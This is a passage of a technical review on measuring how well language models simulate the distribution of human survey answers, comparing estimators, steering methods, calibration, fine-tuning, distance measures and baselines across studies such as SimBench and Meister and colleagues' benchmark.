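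The gap also varies with the questions. On GlobalOpinionQA alone, GPT-4's is the largest of the five, at 29%, and Opus's falls to 25%.

### How the estimator changes the order of models

Three of the five models have scores for both verbalised distributions and token probabilities, and their order reverses between the two. GPT-4 is best on verbalised distributions, with an error of 0.229, followed by Llama 3 70B with 0.244 and GPT-3.5 with 0.291. GPT-3.5 is best on token probabilities, with an error of 0.455, followed by Llama 3 70B with 0.495 and GPT-4 with 0.550. The 95% intervals around these figures are at most 0.008 either way, and those of neighbouring models don't overlap, so the sample of questions is unlikely to explain the reversal.

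On token probabilities, all three models have errors above the uniform baseline of 0.363, so a user would do better to give every option the same share. The ranking therefore mostly orders bad estimates, and GPT-3.5's first place in it is no reason to choose that model. GPT-4 seems to fall behind GPT-3.5 because of overconfidence, since it has the lower error once scaling has flattened the probabilities (0.273 against 0.296). GPT-4's probabilities appear to contain more information about which options people prefer, but to exaggerate the preference more.

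The sequence estimator changes the order in a different way. Claude 3 Opus ranks first of five, narrowly ahead of GPT-4, when the models state how people answer, but fourth when they write out a set of answers. The figures for third, fourth and fifth place on the second task are too close to separate with confidence, but Opus is clearly behind GPT-4, with an error of 0.325 compared with 0.278. All five models beat the uniform baseline on both tasks, so both rankings compare models that had some success.

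### Option order and wording

Estimators that rely on letters are also weak because a model may favour a letter or a position in the list regardless of the answer there. Meister and colleagues cite Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), who studied this bias and found that the variation in models' survey answers differs from that in people's.

One remedy is to ask the question with the options in different orders and average the results, but this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 60% of a group agrees with a statement and 40% disagrees, and a model puts 80% on whichever option comes first. If "agree" is first, the model's error is 0.20. If "disagree" is first, the model puts 20% on "agree" and its error is 0.40. Averaging the two orders gives an even split and an error of 0.10, lower than in either order, even though the model's answers contain no information about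 the group. It is safer to report the error for each order as well as for the average.

Stated percentages may be less sensitive to order, because the model doesn't have to choose a single letter. The best evidence for this comes from the airport study, in which Huang and colleagues shuffled the list of airports 15 times and reworded the prompt in five ways. Summary figures, such as the number of airports named, typically varied by about 10% of their average under both shuffling and rewording. Chicago O'Hare stayed in the top five in every shuffle.

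They conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. Llama models of three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, named the same first choice for only 5% to 30% of the traveller profiles. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.36 to 0.50. Changing the traveller's age in the prompt gave a divergence of 0.33, and adding a profile to a prompt without one gave 0.13.

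Travellers of different ages may really prefer different places, so changing the age isn't just a change of wording. For true rewording, Huang and colleagues report how much the summary figures varied, but two distributions can include the same number of airports without including the same ones. O'Hare is also such a busy hub that it would be surprising if it dropped out. The study is good evidence that models disagree, but weaker evidence that wording hardly matters. It also has no human data for comparison, so it can't show which model was closest to real travellers.

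Results from survey questions may be more sensitive to wording than results from lists of airports. Meister and colleagues cite studies in which models' answers changed when researchers reworded or negated a question. They didn't test such changes themselves because they were studying larger design choices. They computed their confidence intervals by resampling the questions, so the intervals don't include the uncertainty from asking each question in only one way.

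### Comparing base models with tuned models

SimBench uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones. To check this choice, Hu and colleagues ran several tuned models both ways. Stated percentages did better for every model, and many models scored far below 0 on token probabilities, which is much worse than a uniform guess. The comparison was published as a chart without a table of figures, but it agrees with Meister and colleagues' result and covers other models and many more kinds of question.

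Using each model's better estimator makes sense for someone who wants the best available simulator, but it becomes a problem when Hu and colleagues ask what instruction tuning does to a model. They compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. On questions where people largely agree, the tuned version scored up to 40 points higher. Its lead shrank as people's answers became more evenly spread, and it fell behind on the most divided questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that tuning helps on questions with a consensus and hurts where opinions are diverse.

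The comparison changes both the tuning and the estimator, though. Llama 3.1 70B scores 1.2 as a base model and 16.6 after tuning, but the first score comes from token probabilities and the second from stated percentages. The improvement could come from the tuning, the estimator or both. If both versions were scored from token probabilities, the comparison would look very different, since many tuned models scored far below 0 when measured that way.

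Hu and colleagues try to separate the causes with a statistical analysis. It splits the effect of tuning into a loss of 1.74 points, because tuned models' distributions are more concentrated, and a gain of 6.46 points that concentration doesn't explain. They think the gain probably comes from following instructions better. But tuning and the chance to state percentages always occur together in the data, so the gain could also come from the estimator, and the analysis can't separate the two explanations.

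The base models may do well on divided questions mainly because their distributions are flat, and not because they can predict which questions divide people. A uniform guess is also most accurate when people's answers are evenly spread, and most of the base models scored between 0 and 16, which is only a little better than a uniform guess overall.

The same issue affects Centaur, a Llama model further trained on data from psychology experiments. SimBench lists it among the base models with a score of 8.5, and Hu and colleagues compare that score with the 16.6 of the general-purpose tuned Llama. Comparing Centaur with the plain base model, which scored 1.2, is fairer because both models' answer distributions are estimated from token probabilities.

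A better experiment would score all the models with both estimators. Hu and colleagues already have some of the results for tuned models. Asking base models for percentages is harder because they only continue text, but an evaluator could show them a few questions with the percentages filled in and let them continue the pattern.

### Describing a population or behaving like one

Researchers disagree about which of these abilities a ranking should measure. Hu and colleagues use stated percentages for tuned models because they give better scores. Meister and colleagues see these percentages as a measure of knowledge, and treat the weaker results for sequences as a problem for future work to solve. *Speak vs. Know* argues that a good score for stated percentages may not describe the model at all, because the model's actual answers come from its token probabilities.

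*Speak vs. Know* tested this with three tuned models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 3.1 32B) on questions from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 66 countries and regions. When the prompt named a country, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability on 37% of questions. On those questions, the model would name one answer as the most common but give another if it had to answer as someone from that country.

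Stated percentages still matched the human distributions better. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored between 0.84 and 0.88, while token probabilities scored between 0.77 and 0.80. The two were about equally good at picking the most common human answer, but they differed in how evenly they spread probability across the options. This was measured by normalised entropy, which is 0 if one option gets everything and 1 if all options get the same share. People's answers averaged 0.77. The stated percentages were a little too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. So stated percentages did better in this test mainly because they reflected more accurately how much people disagree.

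The researchers propose a compromise, a weighted average of the two distributions:

$$\mathcal{D} = w\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{verbalised}}$$

They choose the weight $w$ so that the average usually has the same top answer as the token probabilities while staying close to the stated percentages. They tested this method with six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used. Agreement with the model's own top answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the total variation distance from the human answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338.

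They describe that rise as slight, but it is 17% more error. The blend does agree more often with an answer, but in the World Values Survey test that answer was no more accurate than the one it replaced. The blend wins on their combined score, which is the agreement rate minus the distance, but that score gives a percentage point of agreement the same weight as a percentage point of accuracy. A pollster would have no reason to weight them equally. The model doesn't output the blended distribution either, so anyone who wanted simulated respondents from it would still need a separate program to draw them.

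That kind of program is also the main reason to rank models on description. Once a model has stated that 55% of a group would choose A, a random number generator can produce any number of simulated answers in that proportion. Meister and colleagues recommend this for models with a large knowledge-to-simulation gap, although they note that existing simulations of people don't work this way. A model's inability to behave randomly doesn't matter if the user only needs the shares for one question.

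The method of reading out a distribution matters more when simulated people hold a conversation or make a series of choices, because the model itself then produces their behaviour. The percentages a model states are a poor guide to how such a simulation will turn out, and token probabilities for a single letter may not be much better if the simulated people speak in full sentences. The most relevant test is to run the simulation with the prompts and temperature that its users intend, and count what the simulated people do. At a temperature of 0, for instance, 100 simulated people with the same description would probably all give the same answer, even if the model can describe well how such people disagree.

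Even a survey can require this kind of test, because answers to different questions are related. Someone who wants stricter gun laws, for example, is more likely to favour other policies that Democrats support. If a program draws each answer separately from stated percentages, the totals for every question can be right while the simulated respondents hold combinations of opinions that few real people hold. Asking the model for the percentage of people with each combination quickly becomes impractical as questions are added, since ten questions with four options each have 1,048,576 combinations.

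## Telling the model whose answers to predict

Before a model can predict how Democrats answer a question, the evaluator has to tell it that Democrats are the target. A short label is enough, but the evaluator can also supply some of the group's past answers, ask in the group's own language, correct the model's output with survey data, or train the model further. If the evaluator adds human data, a good score no longer reflects only what the model had already learned.

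### Labels and examples

Meister and colleagues compare three steering methods. With no steering, the prompt contains the question and doesn't mention any group. Persona steering adds a group label, as in "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." Few-shot steering adds the label and five other questions, each with the true distribution of that group's answers. This imitates a situation where a survey team already has data on similar questions.

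To choose the five examples, the researchers first use text embeddings to find the ten questions most similar to the target. Some are near-duplicates, especially in OpinionQA, because a poll often includes several variants of a question. A model could score well by copying the distribution from a variant, so the researchers keep the five questions "most distinct in output distribution". In the instructions for their human participants, for example, the target question is whether driverless vehicles would change the number of people killed or injured in traffic. The examples give Gen Z's answers about how much they had heard of these vehicles, whether city traffic would fall and whether drivers would lose their jobs.

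Meister and colleagues don't say what the five distributions must be distinct from, but their aim of preventing copying suggests they mean the target question's distribution. In that case, the selection uses the answers the model has to predict, so a survey team couldn't repeat it for a new question. Selecting examples this way would also make the test harder than real use, since a team would keep its closest examples.

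### How steering changes each model's error

Each cell below gives the error for stated percentages with no steering, with a label, and with a label and examples, in that order. Meister and colleagues published no unsteered results for GlobalOpinionQA.

| Model | OpinionQA | Books | GlobalOpinionQA (label, then examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.452 → 0.238 → 0.146 | 0.210 → 0.285 → 0.207 | 0.275 → 0.208 |
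| GPT-4 | 0.400 → 0.181 → 0.179 | 0.230 → 0.248 → 0.208 | 0.319 → 0.237 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.396 → 0.226 → 0.211 | 0.237 → 0.257 → 0.208 | 0.327 → 0.234 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.427 → 0.222 → 0.200 | 0.265 → 0.297 → 0.221 | 0.333 → 0.252 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.394 → 0.292 → 0.280 | about 0.22 → 0.239 → 0.226 | 0.397 → 0.314 |
| Uniform guess | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.486 |

Adding examples to the label lowered the error in all 15 comparisons. The error fell by 0.067 to 0.093 for every model on GlobalOpinionQA, but on OpinionQA the drop ranged from almost nothing for GPT-4 to 0.092 for Opus. When the model has to write out 30 answers, examples don't always help, and they raised GPT-3.5's error on OpinionQA from 0.317 to 0.339.

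On OpinionQA, the label alone made a bigger difference than the examples. But without a label, all five models did worse than a uniform guess, which is surprising given how much they have learned about Americans. They may have given something closer to their own default answer than an estimate of how people's answers divide. If so, a label would help both by naming the group and by making clear that the task is to describe people. A prompt asking about "Americans" would separate these effects. In the condition without steering, Meister and colleagues asked their human participants to estimate the answers of Americans as a whole, but they describe the models' prompt as having no demographic or identity markers.

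On the book ratings, the label raised every model's error, and with a label all five did worse than a uniform guess. The rise was largest for Opus, at 0.075, and smallest for GPT-4, at 0.018. Meister and colleagues don't say which human answers they compared the unsteered output with, so it's unclear how much of the rise the label caused. Their formula averages over groups, which suggests that they used each group's ratings. If they used everyone's ratings, part of the rise would come from switching to a single group's ratings, where each book has fewer raters and the share giving each rating varies more by chance. But that switch would affect all five models to a similar degree, so it can't easily explain why Opus's error rose four times as much as GPT-4's.

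The comparison between a label and a label with examples doesn't have this problem, because both name a group. Opus's error fell from 0.285 to 0.207 when the prompt also showed how the group had rated five other books, so Opus could predict the group much better than it did from the label alone. The pattern was stronger when the models wrote out sample answers. Opus's error rose from 0.316 without a label to 0.483 with one, and adding examples lowered it to 0.334, still slightly higher than without a label.

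### Simulated Democrats who read too much

Meister and colleagues trace part of the error on books to a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers. Averaged over the 235 books and the five models, simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a book 13% of the time and "very likely" to read it 25% of the time. For the real Democrats in the sample, the figures were 33% and 12%. The models also treated Democrats as keener readers than Republicans. Giving the models examples of real ratings greatly reduced the gap.

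This mistake is large enough to account for much of the models' error. A model that puts 20 percentage points too few on one option, averaged over all the books, has an average total variation distance of at least 0.20, even if it correctly predicts which books Democrats prefer. A uniform guess puts 25% on "very unlikely", which is much closer to the real 33%, so it has an advantage over a model whose predictions reflect a detailed but wrong picture of Democrats.

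The five examples may help mainly by showing that most people don't want to read most books. That would correct the error without teaching the model anything about Democrats in particular. An evaluator could check this by giving the model Republicans' ratings as examples and asking it to predict Democrats'. If the Republicans' ratings helped as much, the benefit would come from learning about readers in general.

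Human participants who saw only the label made the same kind of mistake, though a smaller one. Belonging to the group helped them little. On OpinionQA, their average error was 0.297 when guessing for their own group and 0.322 for another group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. For the books, they did slightly worse when guessing for their own group.

### Groups that are harder to predict

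Hu and colleagues instead used SimBench to compare a model's score on predicting everyone's answers to a question with its score on predicting one group's answers. If the second score is lower, the model predicts the group less well than the whole population. This doesn't mean that the label made the model's prediction for the group worse, since the two predictions have different targets.

All five models in this comparison lost points, from 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extra reasoning. The loss varied more between kinds of group than between models. Scores fell by 9.9 points when Hu and colleagues defined the group by how religious people were or how often they practised, and by about 5 points for political views and for religious affiliation. They fell by only 1.5 points for age and 1.2 points for gender.

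Men and women give similar answers to many questions, so a model that ignores gender loses little accuracy. People who practise a religion and people who don't probably differ more, so a model's errors can be larger. Hu and colleagues regard the losses as an upper bound, because they selected these questions for their differences between groups. Smaller groups also have noisier reference distributions, which would lower a model's score on them even if it predicted every group equally well.

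### Naming a country or changing the language

The wording of a label matters too. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares four prompts on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt only translates the question. The other three also translate it, but one adds that the user comes from the country, one tells the model to answer as if it came from there, and one has the model predict how someone from there would answer. The researchers measured how much closer each prompt brought the model's answer to the human distribution, compared with its default answer in English. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative result means the answer moved further away.

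| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models and made no difference for Claude. Gemini's narrow lead isn't very informative, because the model gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

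Gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, whose answers differ greatly from the models' default answers. For Britain, Canada and the US, GPT-5.4 gained at most 0.025, and Qwen's answers moved away from the human ones. The models adjusted best on religion, where a broad idea of a country is enough to predict, for example, that Jordanians consider God important. GPT-5.4 did much worse on trust in institutions, overestimating it in India and missing its unusually high level in China.

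Each model chose one option per question, so the study is limited as a test of distributions. A label could move the model's answer towards the middle of a country's opinion, but the output could not show how people's answers were divided.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models for percentages instead and reached a more favourable conclusion about translating the questions. They put 144 World Values Survey questions to eight models, covering ten countries that each ran the survey in a single language. They tested translation without steering, with a label, and with a label and examples, and report that it was effective in over 82% of the 240 cases. Durmus and colleagues had found no such benefit in 2023, when they translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and used token probabilities.

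With an English prompt and no steering, the average score for China was 0.812, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Writing the whole prompt in Chinese raised it to 0.837, about as much as adding a label in English did (0.836). Combining a label, examples and Chinese raised it to 0.877. Using the country's language doesn't always help, even for strong models. Without a label, GPT-5 scored 0.883 for Germany in English and 0.880 in German.

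These studies may disagree partly because they asked models for different kinds of answer. Changing the language could improve the percentages a model states for the less popular options without improving the single answer it chooses. The two recent studies also used mostly different models and countries, so settling the question would require asking the same models for both kinds of answer.

When translating a question into German improves the match, it may do so mainly because the model sees the wording that German respondents saw, which removes any error caused by differences between translations. Culture may have little to do with it. Researchers could test this by putting the question in Chinese and asking how Germans would answer. If that also improved the match, the model would not be using German as a clue to German opinion.

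### Correcting the output with survey data

An evaluator can leave the prompt unchanged and correct the model's distribution afterwards. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, call this supervised calibration. They took 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. They broke the answers down by traits such as region, income and political views, which gave 4,500 human distributions. They tested 15 models with and without a group in the prompt, using one method in which the model states percentages and two that collect five single answers.

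They then trained a regression to predict the human share for an option from the model's share. Suppose a model gave four options 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, while people gave them 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. Each option provides one training pair, such as (0.60, 0.25) for the first. After training on many such pairs, the regression corrected each share separately, and the researchers rescaled the results to add up to 1. They fitted a separate regression for every combination of dataset, model, method and type of prompt, using 80% of the questions for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing.

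The score uses Wasserstein distance and is 100 for a perfect match. Calibration raised it in 94.8% of settings and by 16.3 points on average. Most of that gain came from the methods that use five single answers, which give very crude distributions. When models stated percentages, the average score over the five main models rose from 80.1 to 85.1 without a group in the prompt, and from 81.1 to 86.2 with one.

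Calibration greatly reduced the differences between models. With stated percentages and no group in the prompt, the five models' averages ranged from 70.6 for OLMo-2 7B to 85.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet before calibration, and from 83.8 to 86.6 after it. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters less after calibration. They also found that one to ten example distributions were often enough to calibrate a model.

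The published scores suggest a less encouraging reason for some of this. On the World Values Survey without a group in the prompt, Claude, Llama and Mistral scored 77.1, 66.0 and 74.3 for people with high incomes. After calibration, all three scored 82.2. Their calibrated scores were also identical for middle incomes (80.2) and low incomes (82.4). Three different models would be unlikely to match like this unless the regressions gave no weight to the models' predictions. Such a regression gives every option the same value, which rescaling turns into equal probabilities. In those settings, calibration probably discarded the models' predictions, so the choice of model no longer affected the score.

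This doesn't apply everywhere. Claude scored 91.7 on OpinionQA both before and after calibration, and several models scored above 82 on the World Values Survey once the prompt named a group. But Kambhatla and colleagues don't show how a uniform guess would score on the same test questions, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from improving the models' predictions and how much from flattening them.

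Calibration also affects groups unevenly. With no group in the prompt, the average score for Southern Africa rose from 74.4 to 85.9, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6. The regression applies one correction to all groups, so a correction that suits most of them can make predictions worse where they were already good. But the tests contain only four to six examples for each group, and few of the changes are statistically significant.

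Their results also show little benefit from labels. Naming the group raised the average for stated percentages by only one point and made no real difference on OpinionQA, where Meister and colleagues found a large gain. The two teams used different questions, distance measures and labels. Kambhatla and colleagues ask the model to play one person, using prompts such as "Imagine you are" followed by a trait, while Meister and colleagues ask it about a group.

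### Training on human distributions

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen data, can build the human answers into the model itself. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on questions from OpinionQA. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_x \sum_v P(v \mid x)\,\log Q(v \mid x)$$

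where $P(v \mid x)$ is the share of people who chose option $v$ on question $x$ and $Q(v \mid x)$ is the model's token probability for it. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are equal. If 54% of people chose an option, the model does best by giving it a probability of 54%, whereas training on the majority answer alone would push the probability towards 100%.

Fine-tuning reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions that the model hadn't seen in training. Flattening all the model's distributions with a single temperature reduced the distance only to 0.17, so fine-tuning did more than make the model less confident overall. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance.

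How far such training carries over is less clear. Jo found that improvement on another topic depended on how closely it was related to the training topic. Questions about politics, for example, are closely related to questions about trust in institutions. Jo also trained the model on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and it then lost some of its ability to write creatively. This workshop paper covers one small model and compares its answers only with those of the US public as a whole, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning helps a model tell groups apart.

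SimBench was a harder test of generalisation for the psychology model Centaur, because it covers many tasks besides the laboratory experiments in Centaur's training data. Centaur performed only slightly better than its base model.

### Knowledge of a group or skill with data

Persona steering gives a model only a label for the group, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. A ranking under this method comes closest to measuring that knowledge, but it also depends on whether the model treats the task as describing people rather than answering for itself. When the prompt contains five true distributions, the ranking also measures how well the model uses evidence. On OpinionQA, these examples hardly changed GPT-4's error but reduced Opus's by more than a third. Either Opus had learned less about the groups or it needed the examples to express what it had learned, and the scores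 can't distinguish these explanations. The leaderboard weights both steering methods equally, so its overall figure combines knowledge of the groups with the ability to use evidence.

Using data well is a valuable skill, but judging it requires a comparison with a simple method that gets the same data. For the books, an evaluator could use the group's average rating of the five example books as the prediction, since all the books are rated on the same four-point scale. A model that can't beat that average has added nothing to the survey data in its prompt. Similarly, running the calibration regression without any model output would have shown whether the models contributed to the final scores.

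The right ranking also depends on what data the user has. Few-shot results matter most to a polling company with years of answers from Republicans, preferably results from tests that leave in the closest past questions. Someone studying a group that nobody has surveyed can only give the model a label for the group. The published scores may be too optimistic for such groups, because they all come from groups that researchers had already surveyed. Many of those, such as Democrats and Republicans, are also among the most written about.

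## Measuring the distance and judging whether it is small

Once an evaluator has chosen the reference data, the estimator and the steering method, they have two lists of shares for each question, one from people and one from the model. They then have to choose how to measure the gap between the lists and decide what counts as a small gap. On the book ratings, for example, Claude 3 Opus's lowest error was 0.207. Whether that is good depends on how low an error someone could get without knowing anything about the group, and on how close to 0 a perfect model could get.

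### Measures that ignore the order of the options

Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure in training language models, but it works poorly here. If $P$ is the human distribution and $Q$ is the model's, $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite whenever the model gives 0% to an option that somebody chose. In a three-option example from Meister and colleagues, people's shares are 60%, 35% and 5% and the model's are 60%, 40% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.05, but the divergence is infinite because the third option adds $0.05 \log(0.05/0)$. One such question would make the model's average over the whole benchmark infinite. Models easily produce these zeros when they state whole percentages or write out 30 answers.

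An evaluator could replace each zero with a small number, but the result depends on which number they pick. If the model's shares become 60%, 39% and 1%, the divergence is 0.043. If they become 60%, 39.99% and 0.01%, it is 0.264, about six times as large. Total variation rises only from 0.04 to 0.05.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

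$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$M$ is above 0 for every option that appears in either list, so the result is always finite. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1, and in the example above it is 0.026.

Jensen–Shannon divergence still rises faster than total variation when a model misses a small minority. If people split 50% to 50% and a model predicts 60% to 40%, the divergence is 0.007. If people split 10% to 90% and the model predicts 0% to 100%, the model is again off by 10 points, but the divergence is 0.052, about seven times as large. Someone worried about small groups of dissenters disappearing from a simulation might prefer this measure. Total variation is better for someone who wants to know how many percentage points a forecast will be off by, because it equals the largest error the model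 makes on any combination of options. If the total variation distance is 0.2, the model's figure for "agree" and "strongly agree" together can't be off by more than 20 points.

### Near and far misses on a scale

Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. Suppose 40% of people choose the first option on a four-point scale, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. Two hypothetical models both underestimate the first option by 20 percentage points. Model A adds those points to the second option, and Model B adds them to the fourth.

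| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted shares (%) | 20, 50, 20, 10 | 20, 30, 20, 30 |
| Total variation distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Rank correlation | 0.63 | −0.45 |

Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the share of people moved times the number of steps. Model A places 20% of people one step from their true answer, so its distance is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Model B places them three steps away, so its distance is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. For any ordered scale, an evaluator can compute the distance by keeping a running total of the shares in each distribution, starting from the first option, and summing the absolute differences between the two totals at each option.

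Model B's mistake seems worse, because it moves people from one end of the scale to the other. But Wasserstein distance requires a distance between every pair of options, and evaluators usually assume that all steps are equal. The step from "very unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely" to read a book may not be the same size as the step from unlikely to likely. When the options have no order, as with brands of noodles, the measure adds nothing useful. Wasserstein distance also depends on the units. If the evaluator divides by the length of the scale so that the maximum is 1, the two distances become 0.07 and 0.20.

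The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also higher for Model B, but only because fewer people chose the fourth option. Shuffling the options would not change the divergence.

Rank correlation compares how the model and people order the options by popularity. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The sizes of the shares don't affect it, so a model that predicted 97%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5% here would get a 1, despite a total variation distance of 0.57. Rank correlation is undefined for a uniform guess, which has no order.

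Meister and colleagues also report expected calibration error for the three models with token probabilities. Researchers usually compute it by grouping options to which a model gave similar shares, then comparing those shares with people's average share for the same options. Llama 3 70B does best on this measure, with 0.13, followed by GPT-3.5 with 0.20 and GPT-4 with 0.28, whereas GPT-3.5 has the lowest total variation distance. Calibration error is a poor way to rank models on this task because errors on different questions can cancel out. For example, a uniform guess on four-option questions gives every option 25%, which is also the average human share of an option, so its calibration error is 0.

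### How much the choice of measure changed in SimBench

Hu and colleagues scored eight of their strongest models with three measures to check whether their results depend on the choice of measure. They report a correlation of 0.92 between total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, and of −0.57 between total variation and rank correlation. The second figure is negative because a good model has a low total variation and a high rank correlation. They conclude that their comparisons between models hold under all three measures.

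The averages they publish for the eight models give stronger correlations than these, 0.98 and −0.93. They must have computed the weaker ones at a finer level, perhaps from individual questions. If so, the measures often disagree on individual questions, especially about whether the model has the options in the right order, and most of the disagreement disappears when the results are averaged.

Some of it remains, as the models in the middle of the group show:

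| Model | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.209 (3rd) | 0.070 (5th) | 0.646 (3rd) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.211 (4th) | 0.069 (joint 3rd) | 0.623 (4th) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.216 (5th) | 0.069 (joint 3rd) | 0.620 (6th) |

GPT-4.1 falls from third to fifth because of a difference of 0.001, which is too small to justify choosing a DeepSeek model over it. DeepSeek-V3 is significantly behind DeepSeek-R1 on the SimBench score, which uses total variation, but level with it on Jensen–Shannon divergence. This may be because DeepSeek-V3 less often assigns almost no probability to options that a few people choose. Those errors raise the divergence most, but the averages aren't enough to confirm that they explain the change.

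All eight models in the check are tuned models that state percentages. The choice of measure may matter more when comparing them with base models, whose token probabilities are rarely exactly 0. Jensen–Shannon divergence would probably narrow the tuned models' lead, because it heavily penalizes stating 0% for an option that some people chose.

### What a guess would score

Each of these distances needs a baseline for comparison. The simplest is a uniform distribution, which assumes no knowledge of the answers. Its error ranges from 0.223 on the book ratings to 0.486 on GlobalOpinionQA, so an error of 0.24 would be worse than the baseline on the book ratings but about half the baseline error on GlobalOpinionQA.

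A second baseline puts all the probability on the most common human answer to each question. It does far worse than a uniform guess, even though it requires knowing that answer in advance. Its average error over the three datasets is 0.712 in Meister and colleagues' leaderboard and 0.707 in their text.

These majority figures don't fit their description, though. The error of a majority guess is the share of people who chose something else. For the books, the reported error is 0.700, so the most popular rating would average only 30% of answers. With four ratings, at most three can be above 25%, and if none is above 30%, a uniform guess can be off by at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, but its reported error is 0.223. If that figure is right, the majority error must be between 0.53 and 0.68. The uniform guess still has a much lower error, but the exact majority scores aren't reliable.

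*Beyond Averages* uses a more demanding baseline. Its data come from a 2010 experiment in which people said whether they would buy instant noodles, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs they would take. They answered under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift for one of the brands. The data have never been public, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. The baseline pools the answers from all 12 promotions and predicts the same distribution for each one, so it has the right overall spread but no information about the effect of any particular promotion.

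No model beat the pooled answers at predicting how many packs people would buy. The pooled answers had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.641 packs, compared with 1.467 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did partly predict which promotions would sell more, with a correlation of 0.77 between its average quantities and people's. But it predicted the spread of quantities badly, which this correlation doesn't measure.

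The models needed little skill to get tiny distances on whether people would buy at all, because about 95% would. Four of the ten models predicted a purchase every time and still had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.025. The pooled answers had a divergence of 0.001. The uniform guess had 0.209, so comparing the models with it would make even those four look good.

The models did better on the choice of brand. Five of the ten beat the pooled answers, which had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.074, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had 0.014. The choice of measure also changes how two models compare with the pooled answers. Gemini and GPT-5.2 had a lower average error per brand, at 0.160 and 0.133 against 0.180, but a higher divergence, at 0.081 and 0.075 against 0.074. With three brands, total variation is one and a half times the average error per brand, so the distances are 0.24 for Gemini,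 0.20 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for the pooled answers if the researchers averaged over the same cases.

The pooled baseline has an advantage because it uses human answers that the models never saw, so a model that loses to it may still have some useful information about noodles. But if the models do lose, a company with old sales data should try using that data directly before it pays for a simulation. The equivalent baseline for opinion surveys uses the whole country's answers to predict each group's. If a model's predictions for Democrats are no closer to their actual answers than the national figures are, the comparison doesn't show that the model captures how Democrats differ from other Americans.

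### What people would guess

Meister and colleagues also asked people to do the models' task. They recruited 246 participants for OpinionQA and 374 for the books through Prolific, not counting the version without a group label. Each participant first gave their own answer, then estimated the percentages for a group, given either the group's label alone or the label with examples. They left out GlobalOpinionQA because good estimates would have required people who know each country well.

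The human error, averaged over the two datasets and both kinds of prompt, was 0.250. GPT-4's error was 0.204 when it stated percentages, and three other models also did better than people. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than people, with 0.259. A uniform guess would have scored about 0.302.

Each question had four human guesses, and the resulting error depends on whether the researchers averaged the guesses first or averaged each person's error. If one person guesses 70% for an option, another guesses 50%, and the true figure is 60%, each has an error of 0.10. Averaging those errors gives 0.10, but averaging the guesses first gives an error of 0. Meister and colleagues write that they "compute the average over annotators per question", which could mean either.

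Their other results suggest that they averaged people's guesses before scoring them. For each dataset and kind of prompt, they report separate errors for people guessing about their own group and about another group. The mean of these eight errors is 0.276, and the mean of the lower error in each pair is 0.271, so no weighting of the two kinds of guesser can produce 0.250. Averaging the guesses before scoring could, because it can lower the error but never raise it. The 0.250 is therefore probably the error of a small panel, and a typical person working alone probably did worse.

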